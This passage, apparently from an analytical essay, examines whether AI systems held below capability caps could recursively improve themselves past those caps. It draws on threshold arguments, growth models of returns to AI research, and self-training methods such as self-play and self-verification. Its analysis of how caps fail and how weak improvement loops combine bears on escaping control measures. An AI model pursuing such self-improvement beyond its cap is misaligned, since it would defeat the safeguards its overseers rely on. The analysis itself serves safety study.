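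Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted. AM invented mathematical concepts by modifying small pieces of code, and Eurisko could also revise the rules that guided its own search. Both appeared to work well at first, then stalled. Each new structure such a program builds gives it more possible combinations to search, most of which are worthless.

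Hall accepts that the charge of a bootstrap fallacy is fair for these programs, but asks whether it applies to every possible program. He uses "universality" for a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, by analogy with the universal computer, which can run any program that another computer can. Human-level intelligence does not guarantee universality. If people can build an AI equal to themselves, that AI can presumably build another equal, but not necessarily a better one. Hall also distinguishes universality from speed, because a faster program may only reach the same limit sooner.

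One argument he gives against universality is that every known kind of animal learns up to a fixed ceiling. Chimpanzees, for example, will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. A more technical argument is that every learner has to favor some patterns over others, and the more strongly it does so, the faster it learns and the narrower its range. A learner fast enough to be useful would then be too narrow to be universal.

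Evolution is Hall's best counterexample to the idea that search must eventually stall. By the reasoning that explains AM's failure, it should have stopped with single-celled life. He also compares humans with Neanderthals, whose technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, and infers that modern humans crossed a mental threshold. He finds the example of the scientific community most compelling. Individual scientists forget, grow old and get stuck in their assumptions, but the community keeps its results, tries many different assumptions and eventually replaces the ones that fail. Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn and concludes that universality is possible, with science as an example.

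This conclusion is stronger than his evidence. Nobody has seen science reach a limit, but that does not mean it has none. Science also constantly receives new experimental data, instruments, money and people, so it is not a closed loop. Its history does show that a group can keep improving long after any one member would have stopped, which is the same possibility Turing's pile suggests.

Hall comes closer than anyone else to naming a level. He thinks there would have to be a community of AI systems with the ability of research scientists before self-improvement could keep building on itself without limit. This was one reason he wasn't alarmed. He also expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but OpenAI's use of Codex in its own development illustrates that he was wrong about this. The need for a community is no longer much of an obstacle either,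 since developers can run as many copies as they can pay for. The remaining requirement is research ability, and OpenAI still places GPT-6 Astra below its High threshold for that.

The older failures are weaker evidence now than they were in 2007. AlphaZero learned from its own games until it far surpassed human players, so self-improvement doesn't have to stall at a low level. But AlphaZero improved within the rules of board games, which fits Hall's observation that programs learn from experience only inside an area that someone has defined for them.

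### Does a system have to understand itself?

Yampolskiy reports the objection that a system may need greater-than-human ability to start improving itself recursively, but could get that ability only by improving itself. He adds the Munchausen obstacle, which is that a system may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. Each improvement could add complexity and make the system even harder for it to understand. He points out that people have access to their own DNA but still do not know how it produces their intelligence.

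Developers regularly improve AI models that nobody understands, and evolution produced human intelligence with no understanding. Both examples count against the Catch-22 objection, which assumes that improvement requires understanding. The objection also assumes that the system works alone. With human help, a capped system might get past a first step that it could not take by itself, and it might then be able to take the later steps on its own.

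Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that no program can intentionally improve itself. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The program did the rewriting itself, so it could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning would prove that no student ever learns anything. But it does show that "can" is ambiguous, because a test of what a system can do today doesn't measure what it can do after it has had time to change itself.

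Zhang and colleagues make a more careful case for self-understanding. They conjecture that there is an "introspection threshold", and that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it can simulate and evaluate its own operation. They start from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. He proved that for any mechanical procedure that turns one program's text into another's, there is some program that behaves exactly like the one the procedure makes from it. In effect, a program can work with its own complete source code. The simplest example is a quine, a short program that prints itself. Like von Neumann's machine, it uses one description both as instructions and as something to copy.

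Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to a procedure that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies the program's text. This yields a program that simulates, evaluates and rewrites itself, and its output can do the same. They assume that the evaluator and the modifier always return an answer, but not that the answer is good. In this formal model, they prove that such a program can become any possible program through a finite series of rewrites. As a partial converse, they prove that any finite, self-contained program that can deliberately rewrite itself into any other must contain a description of its whole body and an interpreter that can read it.

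A system can reach every possible program without being able to tell which ones are better. Part of the proof uses a modifier that replaces one section of the program with every string of symbols in turn, shortest first, and an evaluator that accepts them all. Given enough time, the modifier writes every program that fits, good or useless. A section of only 1,000 bits, about the length of a sentence, has more than 10^300 possible contents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their conjecture does not guarantee better performance, and that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary rewrite is an improvement.

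They find no evidence that current language models have crossed the introspection threshold. A model has no established access to its own weights, which are far larger than the amount of text it can read at once. Its statements about itself may also repeat patterns in its training data. But a system could pass a cap without crossing this threshold. The theorem doesn't cover a coding agent that rewrites only its scaffold, because the agent isn't capable of complete self-modification, or a model that helps engineers train a successor, because the model isn't self-contained.

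### What a capped system can reach

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to think about the problem without assuming a threshold. He used "capability amplification" for any procedure that uses an AI system to produce a more capable one, for example by having many copies divide up a question and spend longer on it. A level is reachable from a given start if repeated amplification eventually gets there. An obstruction divides all possible systems into a lower and an upper group, such that amplifying a system in the lower group never produces one as good as a system in the upper group.

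A capped system can reach a dangerous one exactly when no obstruction lies between them. To see why, take the group of all systems that the capped system can reach. Amplifying any member of this group produces another member, because the capped system can reach the result through that member. So if every dangerous system is outside the group, the edge of the group is an obstruction.

Christiano hoped there would be no obstructions, because he wanted to turn weak systems that people can supervise into strong ones that people can still trust. But an obstruction would help anyone who relies on a capability cap, because it could keep a system from improving itself past that cap.

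Suppose testers grade systems from 1 to 10, systems become dangerous at 8, and the only obstruction to self-improvement lies between 5 and 6. A cap at 5 keeps a system from improving itself to a dangerous level. A cap at 2 is no safer against amplification and gives up a lot of useful work. A cap at 6 fails despite its margin of two grades, because the system can improve itself the rest of the way. If there is no obstruction, even a cap at 2 only delays the problem, although a long delay may be worth having. The size of the margin therefore matters less than whether it contains an obstruction.

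Abilities do not fit on a single scale. Yampolskiy asks how to rank two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker, and notes that most changes to a general system improve some abilities at the expense of others. Current models are also better at some tasks than others, and extra computation helps them more on some tasks than others. This is a serious problem for any claim that there is one critical level of intelligence. It is less of a problem for Christiano, whose obstruction can be an irregular boundary between combinations of abilities, and for Chalmers, who needs only one ability that can be used to increase itself. This matters for caps because a system could have a low average score and still be on the wrong side of the boundary if it is good at AI research.

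Von Neumann, and Zhang and colleagues, show that formal models have thresholds for what a machine can build or rewrite, but not for whether the result is better. Good, Chalmers and Hall make it plausible that sufficiently able designers could keep improving their successors, while Turing and Yudkowsky mainly explain why the change might be abrupt. None of them can locate the threshold, and better ability tests alone would not locate it, because it does not depend only on the system. AlphaZero, with the same starting ability, would not have improved without the rules of the game as a verifier. More copies, better tools, a new source of feedback or help from people could also remove an obstacle without any change in the capped model.

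For the same reason, experiments in which weak models fail to improve themselves show only that one procedure failed from one starting point. To justify a cap by pointing to a threshold, a developer would need reason to believe that models below it would stall under every procedure users might try, including ones nobody has invented yet.

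## When do improvements compound, and when do they fade?

Developers who cannot find a threshold could still ask how much each gain in a capped system helps produce the next one, and how much harder the next one is to get. Economists have long asked the same questions about technology in general, and since 2025 several groups have adapted economic growth models to AI research.

### The simplest model

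Let S be the amount of useful work an AI system's software does on a given set of chips, and let R be the total research that has gone into that software. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles each time R doubles, so in suitable units S = R^r. Doubling R quadruples S if r is 2, but multiplies S by only about 1.4 if r is 0.5.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the hardware never changes. Better software then works like a larger staff, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, or faster and better ones. These researchers improve the software again, which enlarges the staff further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this loop. In the model, research per year is proportional to S, so with a suitable unit of time R grows at the rate R^r.

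To double software quality, S, cumulative research, R, has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last, but software that is twice as good does the research twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If r is above 1, this factor is below 1, so the doublings speed up and, mathematically, S becomes infinite at a definite date. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

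Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, would then take between 2 and 27 years for the values of r in this table.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 1 year | 7.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
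| 1.1 | 0.94 | 3.4 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 3 weeks | 2.2 years |

At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 2.4 years. No real system can double infinitely many times, so the model must fail before then, but it might fail only after the system has passed a dangerous level.

When r is below 1, growth slows but has no ceiling. In Chalmers's example of a failing series, each gain was half as large as the one before, so intelligence leveled off. With r below 1, each gain is still a full doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Even at r = 0.7, the software eventually passes any given level. Low returns to research therefore give people time to prepare, possibly decades, but don't keep a system below its cap permanently.

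Whether r is just below or just above 1 also makes little difference over a limited distance. Ten doublings take 7.2 years when r is 0.9 and 3.8 years when it is 1.1. For a cap with a finite margin, the size of the margin and the length of the first doubling may matter more than whether r is above or below 1.

The model treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper instead separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, its output per unit of computing on those tasks. A capped system might become a thousand times more efficient at the tasks it can already do, but people would still have to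 do the rest.

### How large are the returns?

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of human researchers had grown. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that the computation needed to run a leading algorithm at a fixed level of performance fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If research effort had also doubled every 15 months, r would be 1. Drawing on several fields, Eth and Davidson concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which would put r above 1. In that case, they argued, the first AI systems able to do all AI research might produce far more advanced ones within months, on the same hardware.

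Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) later put r slightly lower, at about 1, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assumed that software efficiency and research effort (a mix of staff and computing power) both triple each year.

This figure could be wrong by more than a factor of two in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of yearly software progress that range from 1.5-fold, for the initial stage of training at small scale, to tenfold, for the whole development process. If research effort triples each year, the low estimate implies an r of about 0.4 and the high one about 2.1. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings would take about 9,000 years at an r of 0.4 and 19 months at 2.1.

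Research effort is also hard to measure. Outsiders can count a company's employees, but many employees are not researchers, and no company publishes what it spends running AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and software progress has not sped up to match, then r is below 1.

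Dividing one growth rate by the other gives r only while both rates are steady, and a strong feedback loop would make them unsteady. The historical figures also come from human researchers who had more chips every year, whereas the model describes AI researchers whose chips never increase. Economists disagree about whether extra thinking can make up for a fixed supply of experiments. Eth and Davidson recognize this obstacle, and that training each new generation of AI may take months, but they expect more efficient algorithms to shorten both experiments and training runs.

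### A loop that changes strength

A constant r is a strong assumption even without these problems of measurement. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, lets the strength of the loop change as AI improves. His reproduction number is a × χ ÷ σ, and it has three parts:

- The gain, a, is how much a better AI researcher would raise later research productivity if the whole benefit got through.
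- The share χ is the part of the benefit that survives the development pipeline. Some AI-written code fails evaluation, some experiments cannot run safely, and some good ideas never reach the next model. The share can be high even with many people involved, provided that they check and use the AI's work efficiently.
- The hardness σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder.

A small lead grows from one development cycle to the next if the reproduction number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The simplest model is the special case where AI does all the research and nothing gets lost. In that case, a and χ are both 1 and the hardness is 1/r, so the reproduction number equals r.

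Burtsev measures capability on a scale, x, from 0 (the present level) to 1 (the most the current approach to AI can reach). As x rises, more of the AI's work survives the pipeline, but less remains to be discovered. In one of his scenarios, a is 3. The share of work that survives is χ = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)) with k = 10, which climbs steeply from one half toward 1. The hardness is σ = β/(1 − x) with β = 2. These formulas give the following values.

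| Capability x | Gain a | Share χ | Hardness σ | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.74 |

The loop amplifies gains between about x = 0.11 and x = 0.30, and damps them everywhere else.

A system can test as damped at its cap and still amplify later. Suppose a developer caps a system at x = 0 and correctly measures a reproduction number of 0.75. Ordinary research continues, and once it has raised capability to 0.11, the loop starts to amplify. To rule out amplification, the developer would have to show that the number stays below 1 all the way from the cap to the dangerous level. Even then, the damped loop would still add to progress, so it would not be an obstruction in Christiano's sense.

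Burtsev simulated four values of a and compared them with a scenario in which AI does not help AI research. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI) at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8.

| Scenario | Gain a | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 53 |
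| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 12 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

Burtsev offers these intervals as illustrations, not forecasts. He set the timescale so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, in line with a survey of experts. No data determine a, k or β, so he chose values that show different kinds of behavior.

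The pattern across the scenarios is more informative than the dates. In the smooth scaling scenario, the loop never comes close to amplifying, yet it still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. Feedback also shortens the interval between AGI and superintelligence far more than the wait for AGI. Between the first row and the last, the wait for AGI falls to about a fifth, while the interval after it falls to less than a hundredth. If AI reaches the human level somewhat earlier than expected, superintelligence could therefore follow much faster than expected.

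### Delay and the finite runway

An improvement has to go through testing, training and deployment before it can help with research, a cycle that Burtsev assumes takes half a year. However fast research becomes, a small lead can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. If that number is 1.06, the lead would take about six years to double, and observers could not distinguish it from ordinary progress. If the number is 2, the lead could double every six months.

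Speed alone is a poor sign of amplification. In Burtsev's model, more money, chips or staff speed up progress, but they also use up the easy discoveries proportionally faster, so the reproduction number stays the same. Benchmark scores can rise steeply in a damped loop and gently in one that has just begun to amplify. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to measure how much each gain contributes to the next over several development cycles.

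Every amplifying scenario eventually fades because Burtsev assumes that the current approach to AI has a limit and that research becomes harder without bound as AI nears it. The fading is therefore not a finding about AI. He calls the remaining distance to that limit the recursive runway, and even a finite runway may be long enough for a disaster. In the rapid transition scenario, AI passes both AGI and superintelligence within a single period of amplification. A new architecture or training method could then move the limit outward and start another period.

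Cunningham and colleagues give more concrete reasons why an acceleration might stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes of equal cost, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even an infinite speedup of that process would only halve the total cost. Other parts of the work also have little room for improvement. Better programming can at most double the speed of code that already uses half of a chip's capacity.

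They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making an existing model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, which are expensive to test. Progress might then come in spurts, each ending when the parts that AI cannot improve become the main bottleneck. A spurt might also improve narrow abilities, such as optimizing code, without improving the broad abilities that most economic work depends on.

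That would reassure someone who worries about general superintelligence. It would be less reassuring about a cap meant to exclude cyberattacks, because it is also easy to check whether an attack on a piece of software works.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

Burtsev's parameters have no empirical basis yet, but Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related condition from quantities that AI companies could measure. Gains keep accelerating if three factors multiply to more than 1: how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, how much capability rises when software becomes more efficient, and r.

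They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They use the historical relation between training compute and this index to estimate how much software efficiency raises capability, and get a factor of about 6.5. With r at 1, an acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent (1 ÷ 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to sustain an acceleration, Anthropic's research would have had to become at least 15 percent more productive when its staff switched models.

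Cunningham and colleagues put the actual rate at about 9 percent per point. In February 2025, studies found no clear benefit from AI to engineers' productivity. The best models then gained 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spreading that fourfold gain over 16 points gives the 9 percent rate, though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. At 9 percent per point, the three factors multiply to about 0.56, which means that gains currently fade.

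This conclusion depends heavily on r. With the highest estimate of yearly software progress, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which the effect was growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the current rate would be about 17 percent. In a note for METR, two members of the team describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

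Companies can still use the calculation to decide what to measure. The least certain factor is how much a better model speeds up research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized trial comparing research output with and without the better model, which would provide much stronger evidence than engineers' impressions of their own speed.

### Limits to parallel research

Most growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would first have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

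AI research has similar constraints. Many computations in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at the same time but don't make any single run shorter. A million AI researchers also each need something useful to do and a way to learn from one another's results, since a team that rediscovers another team's algorithm adds almost nothing.

Trammell therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology, the tools that let many researchers divide their work and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. Progress at any moment is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for using them all at once.

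If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual models hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, growth still explodes, though later. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise forever. In that last case, an explosion on fixed inputs still requires an r above 1, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees it.

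Nobody has measured how fast this technology improves. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as speeding up the training of the small language model NanoGPT, to find the size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Cunningham and colleagues report a related METR test in which an agent worked on this problem in a single run. The agent found cheap improvements first, and spending beyond the first few thousand dollars achieved little. That is consistent with a loop that fades quickly, although we can't tell from one run whether a well-organized group would have kept finding improvements.

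Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, partly because it offers more than a larger number of researchers. AI researchers could become more intelligent, and future training might make their thinking more varied than people's, though it is currently much less varied. He remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

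This objection is stronger for a capped system than for the systems Trammell has in mind. If a cap holds each copy at a fixed level of intelligence, the system can grow mainly by adding copies or running them more cheaply, and limits to parallel work affect this kind of growth. But the software that coordinates the copies is part of the scaffold, which agents can help improve. Trammell expects a large one-time gain there, because new copies can start with identical knowledge and need no training before they join a project.

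### Weak loops that combine

A loop that fades on its own can be part of a larger one that grows. Suppose each improvement at a laboratory leads to 0.8 further improvements there and 0.4 at a rival that learns from it, and the same rates apply to the rival's improvements. Each laboratory then has a reproduction number of 0.8 by itself, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.2.

Burtsev proves a general version for any number of organizations, without delays. The spectral radius of the matrix of their effects on one another serves as the reproduction number for the whole network. In one simulation, three organizations share their advances freely, though each one's gains would fade if it worked alone. This open group takes 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years for laboratories that share little, even though the open group puts in 20 percent less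 effort. In another simulation, rival blocs put in 20 percent more effort and reach AGI first, but they then take about 4.4 years to reach superintelligence, longer than the open group. He chose these parameters for illustration too.

Improvements spread between companies through published papers, shared tools and employees who change jobs. A regulator could therefore inspect every company, correctly find that none of them amplifies its own gains, and miss that the industry as a whole does. A capped system that is harmless in its own laboratory might also supply what a stronger system elsewhere was missing.

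The same mathematics applies to parts of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years.

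In the simulation, bottlenecks do not change this result if further tasks are automated fast enough. A cap on ability is meant to prevent such rapid automation, so the simulation is more a description of what might happen if the cap failed than of how it would fail.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain an acceleration on its own: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These odds are judgments, and they are higher for the loops working together. Cunningham and colleagues note that the loops through hardware and the wider economy should be slower than the software loop. Those loops should also be easier for people to interrupt, and they depend on money. AI companies currently fund most of their research with outside investment, so the economic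 loop depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn.

### Can measurements rule out a runaway?

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) look for conditions that would prevent capability from becoming infinite in a finite time. Let I be capability, and suppose that it always grows at a rate of at least a × I^p. If p is above 1, capability becomes infinite no later than I₀^(1−p) ÷ (a(p − 1)), where I₀ is its starting level. With a = 1 per year, p = 2 and I₀ = 1, this takes at most one year. If capability instead always grows at a rate of at most a × I^p, where p is at most 1 and a is bounded, it cannot become infinite in a finite time.

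They then consider physical limits. A data center's power supply and temperature limit how fast it can process information, and its memory and network connections set other limits. Their inequality multiplies the lowest of these limits by the improvement the system gets from each unit of processing, which grows with capability. They can rule out infinite growth only if this second factor grows roughly in proportion to capability or more slowly. A fixed power supply is therefore not enough for their proof, which still needs the condition on feedback, in another form.

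Ruling out infinite capability is also a weak guarantee, because with p = 1, capability could stay finite and still grow tenfold every year, passing every dangerous level.

The exponent is also hard to interpret because, over any limited period, it depends on where the scale has its zero. Suppose a score grows in proportion to itself (p = 1) and has reached 100. If testers add 100 points to every past and present score, the exponent they measure at that moment becomes 2, although the AI hasn't changed. Jafari and colleagues fix the zero at a reference date, which makes measurements consistent, but the choice of zero is still arbitrary.

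The statistical test that Jafari and colleagues propose has a more serious weakness. They would estimate p from a laboratory's records and treat a runaway as ruled out if growth stays within the physical limits and the data fail to show that p exceeds 1. But the data may fail to show this because they are sparse or noisy, so a laboratory with poor records would pass more easily than one with good records. They also describe a stricter version, in which even the upper end of the estimate must be no higher than 1. This would at least require positive evidence of safety, but it still covers only the range of capability in the records. In Burtsev's example, a loop measured at 0.75 at the cap starts to amplify a short way above it.

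## Can a system learn more than it already knows from its own output?

Growth models assume that more research leads to better software. Someone might object that this assumption fails for a capped system that works alone. Suppose the system runs in a closed loop, an improvement process that receives no new data, feedback or human judgment from outside. According to this objection, the system can learn only from what it writes, and it can write only what it already knows. If so, the loop might rearrange the system's knowledge but could never add to it, and the cap would hold however long the system worked.

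### The data processing inequality

A theorem called the data processing inequality supports this objection. The mutual information of X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose Y depends on X, and someone computes Z from Y without any other access to X. The theorem states that I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing a record can't increase the information it contains about its subject. For example, if a photograph is equally likely to show either of two twins, no software can determine from the photograph alone which one it shows.

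*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) applies the inequality to learning systems. Let M be an unknown mechanism in the world, D a learner's observations, B its background information and Y the output it produces from D and B. Then I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;D,B), meaning that Y contains no more information about M than D and B do together. A language model whose data end in June cannot deduce the winner of a football match in July, however much of its own output it processes. A compound's unmeasured melting point is a less clear case, because the model may have learned enough physics to calculate it.

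Under the inequality, anything that follows from the data counts as already present, however much computation it takes to derive. The product of two large primes determines both primes, so anyone who has the product has, in this sense, all the information about its factors, even though finding them may take years. Most of what mathematicians do is work out consequences, which adds no information by this measure.

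Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a row of zeros that contains a single 1. The whole row determines where the 1 is, but a learner may have time to inspect only some of the places. With 1,024 places, the row contains 10 bits of information about the position, and a learner that has inspected half of them has gained 5.5 bits on average. Inspecting more places raises that average toward 10 bits without any new data.

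In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that learners with limited computing power need a different measure, and propose "epiplexity", the amount of structure that such a learner can extract from data. In one experiment, they trained language models to predict the results of three very short programs, each of which repeatedly updates a row of cells based on each cell's neighbors. One program produced a regular pattern that the model learned almost at once. Another produced output that looked random, and the model made no progress. The third produced complex but partly predictable output, and the model kept learning from it as training continued. Computation alone had created something worth learning, but only in the third case. Epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure helps with any particular task.

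The inequality therefore does not hold a system to human level in mathematics, programming or games, where answers follow from premises the system already has. It does limit the system's knowledge of outside facts as long as no outside information enters the loop, so that knowledge cannot grow indefinitely. But this limit does not stop the system from inferring a dangerous fact that follows from two harmless papers in its training data.

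### From random moves to superhuman chess

AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is the clearest example of how far a system can get by working out consequences. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues started its network with random weights and gave the system the rules but no human games. The network suggested moves for the search to improve on and estimated the final result from each position. At the end of each game, the rules determined the score (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and training moved the estimates toward the actual scores.

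After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program that already played far above human level. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from better judgment about which moves to consider. It also discovered the 12 most popular human openings on its own. Training took in no outside information, but even four hours of it used a great deal of computation, because 5,000 specialized chips were generating the practice games.

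The rules of chess always give the correct result of a finished game, so AlphaZero could not learn to look like a winner without winning. They also determine exactly which position follows each move, so the search could look ahead without trying anything in the real world. Self-play always provided an opponent of the right strength, because the opponent improved along with AlphaZero. A random player would lose practically every game to Stockfish and have almost nothing to learn from, but when two random players meet, one of them sometimes wins.

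Most tasks lack these advantages. A company may not learn for years whether its strategy was good, and even then luck may explain the result. It also can't simulate its customers exactly. AI research is somewhere in between, because only small training runs can be checked cheaply.

AlphaZero shows that a closed loop can pass the human level, since it learned chess only by playing against itself. It is not evidence of unlimited improvement, because chess has a best possible standard of play.

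### When checking is easier than answering

A language model usually has nothing like the rules of a game to judge its work, but it may be able to judge the work itself, since many problems are easier to check than to solve. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this helps. A model answers each question many times, grades its own answers and discards those with low grades. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If the gap is positive, the model can improve by training on the remaining answers, but if it is zero, the grades don't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

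Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of answering any given question correctly, and a perfect verifier checks its answers. The chance that 16 independent tries all fail is 0.8^16, or about 3 percent, so the model will find a correct answer to about 97 percent of the questions and can train on those answers. If its chance of success is zero, more tries don't help, because the verifier never has a correct answer to accept.

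A few failed tests are weak evidence of a cap if the system has a good verifier and plenty of computation, because the chance of success may be very low without being zero. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries, testers who let it try 16 times will see a success less than 2 percent of the time, and will probably conclude that it can't do the task. A loop that makes 3,000 tries will find at least one success 95 percent of the time.

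Imperfect verifiers let some mistakes through. Suppose one accepts every right answer and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers from the same model, it accepts all 20 right ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so 71 percent of the accepted answers are right. On harder questions, where the model is right only 1 percent of the time, the same verifier accepts 1 right answer and about 10 wrong ones, so only 9 percent of the accepted answers are right. The verifier therefore helps least with the problems furthest above the system's level.

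The result of the next round depends on the kind of mistakes the verifier makes. Suppose the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly and reaches 71 percent accuracy. If the verifier's mistakes are random, another round of filtering raises accuracy to 96 percent. But if the verifier always accepts the same wrong answers, those are the only wrong answers the model still gives, so the verifier accepts everything and accuracy stays at 71 percent.

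Song and colleagues tested open models with up to 72 billion weights, and their results look more like the second case. On grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The answers also became less varied, so later versions solved fewer problems than earlier ones when given many tries per question.

The gap also varied by subject. On factual questions it stayed below one percentage point, even though the largest model got 41 percent right. We would expect this from the data processing inequality, because a model that never learned a date has little basis for recognizing the right one. The largest model in one family solved 9 percent of small sudoku puzzles, and filtering its own answers raised this to 26 percent. Smaller models in that family gained almost nothing.

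When Song and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and used a stronger model to write the answers, the gap shrank, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect. In self-improvement, the same model writes and grades the answers, so its grading has to improve as its writing does.

These models are old now, so the figures give little evidence of what current ones can check. More recent work still finds that outside checks matter. In an experiment described by Chen and colleagues, models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55 percent, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. With a single outside check in the third round, they made progress again.

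### Sharpening what a model already knows

Self-training can sometimes help without any outside check. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) suggest that it extracts "hidden knowledge" that a model has but seldom uses. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, so an unlucky start can lead to a poor answer. The model can easily calculate the probability it assigns to a complete answer, but searching for the most probable one can take an impractical amount of computation. They call any process that shifts a model toward the answers it rates most highly "sharpening". In the simplest version, the model writes several answers to each question, keeps the one it rates highest and trains on the answers it kept.

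In tests on seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 answers often gave better results than the standard method of taking the most probable token at each step. Further training on the selected answers made some of this gain permanent.

Sharpening can also make a model worse. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time and spreads the other 70 percent over dozens of wrong answers, each given at most 5 percent of the time. Complete sharpening raises its accuracy on that question to 100 percent. But if the model gives one of the wrong answers 35 percent of the time, the same training lowers its accuracy from 30 percent to zero.

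If the original model's ratings remain the standard, sharpening ends once the model reliably gives the answers those ratings put highest, so improvement can't continue without limit. Sharpening could still take a model past a human-level cap, because a model that tests below human level may have highest-rated answers that are well above it. Huang and colleagues also prove that the simplest version of sharpening works only if the original model already gives good answers with reasonable probability. In theory, a version that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement.

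Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study what happens when this is repeated and each new model rates the answers for the next round. They prove that a single round can easily fail if the starting model is unsure of itself. After T rounds with n samples each, the chance of failure is at most about

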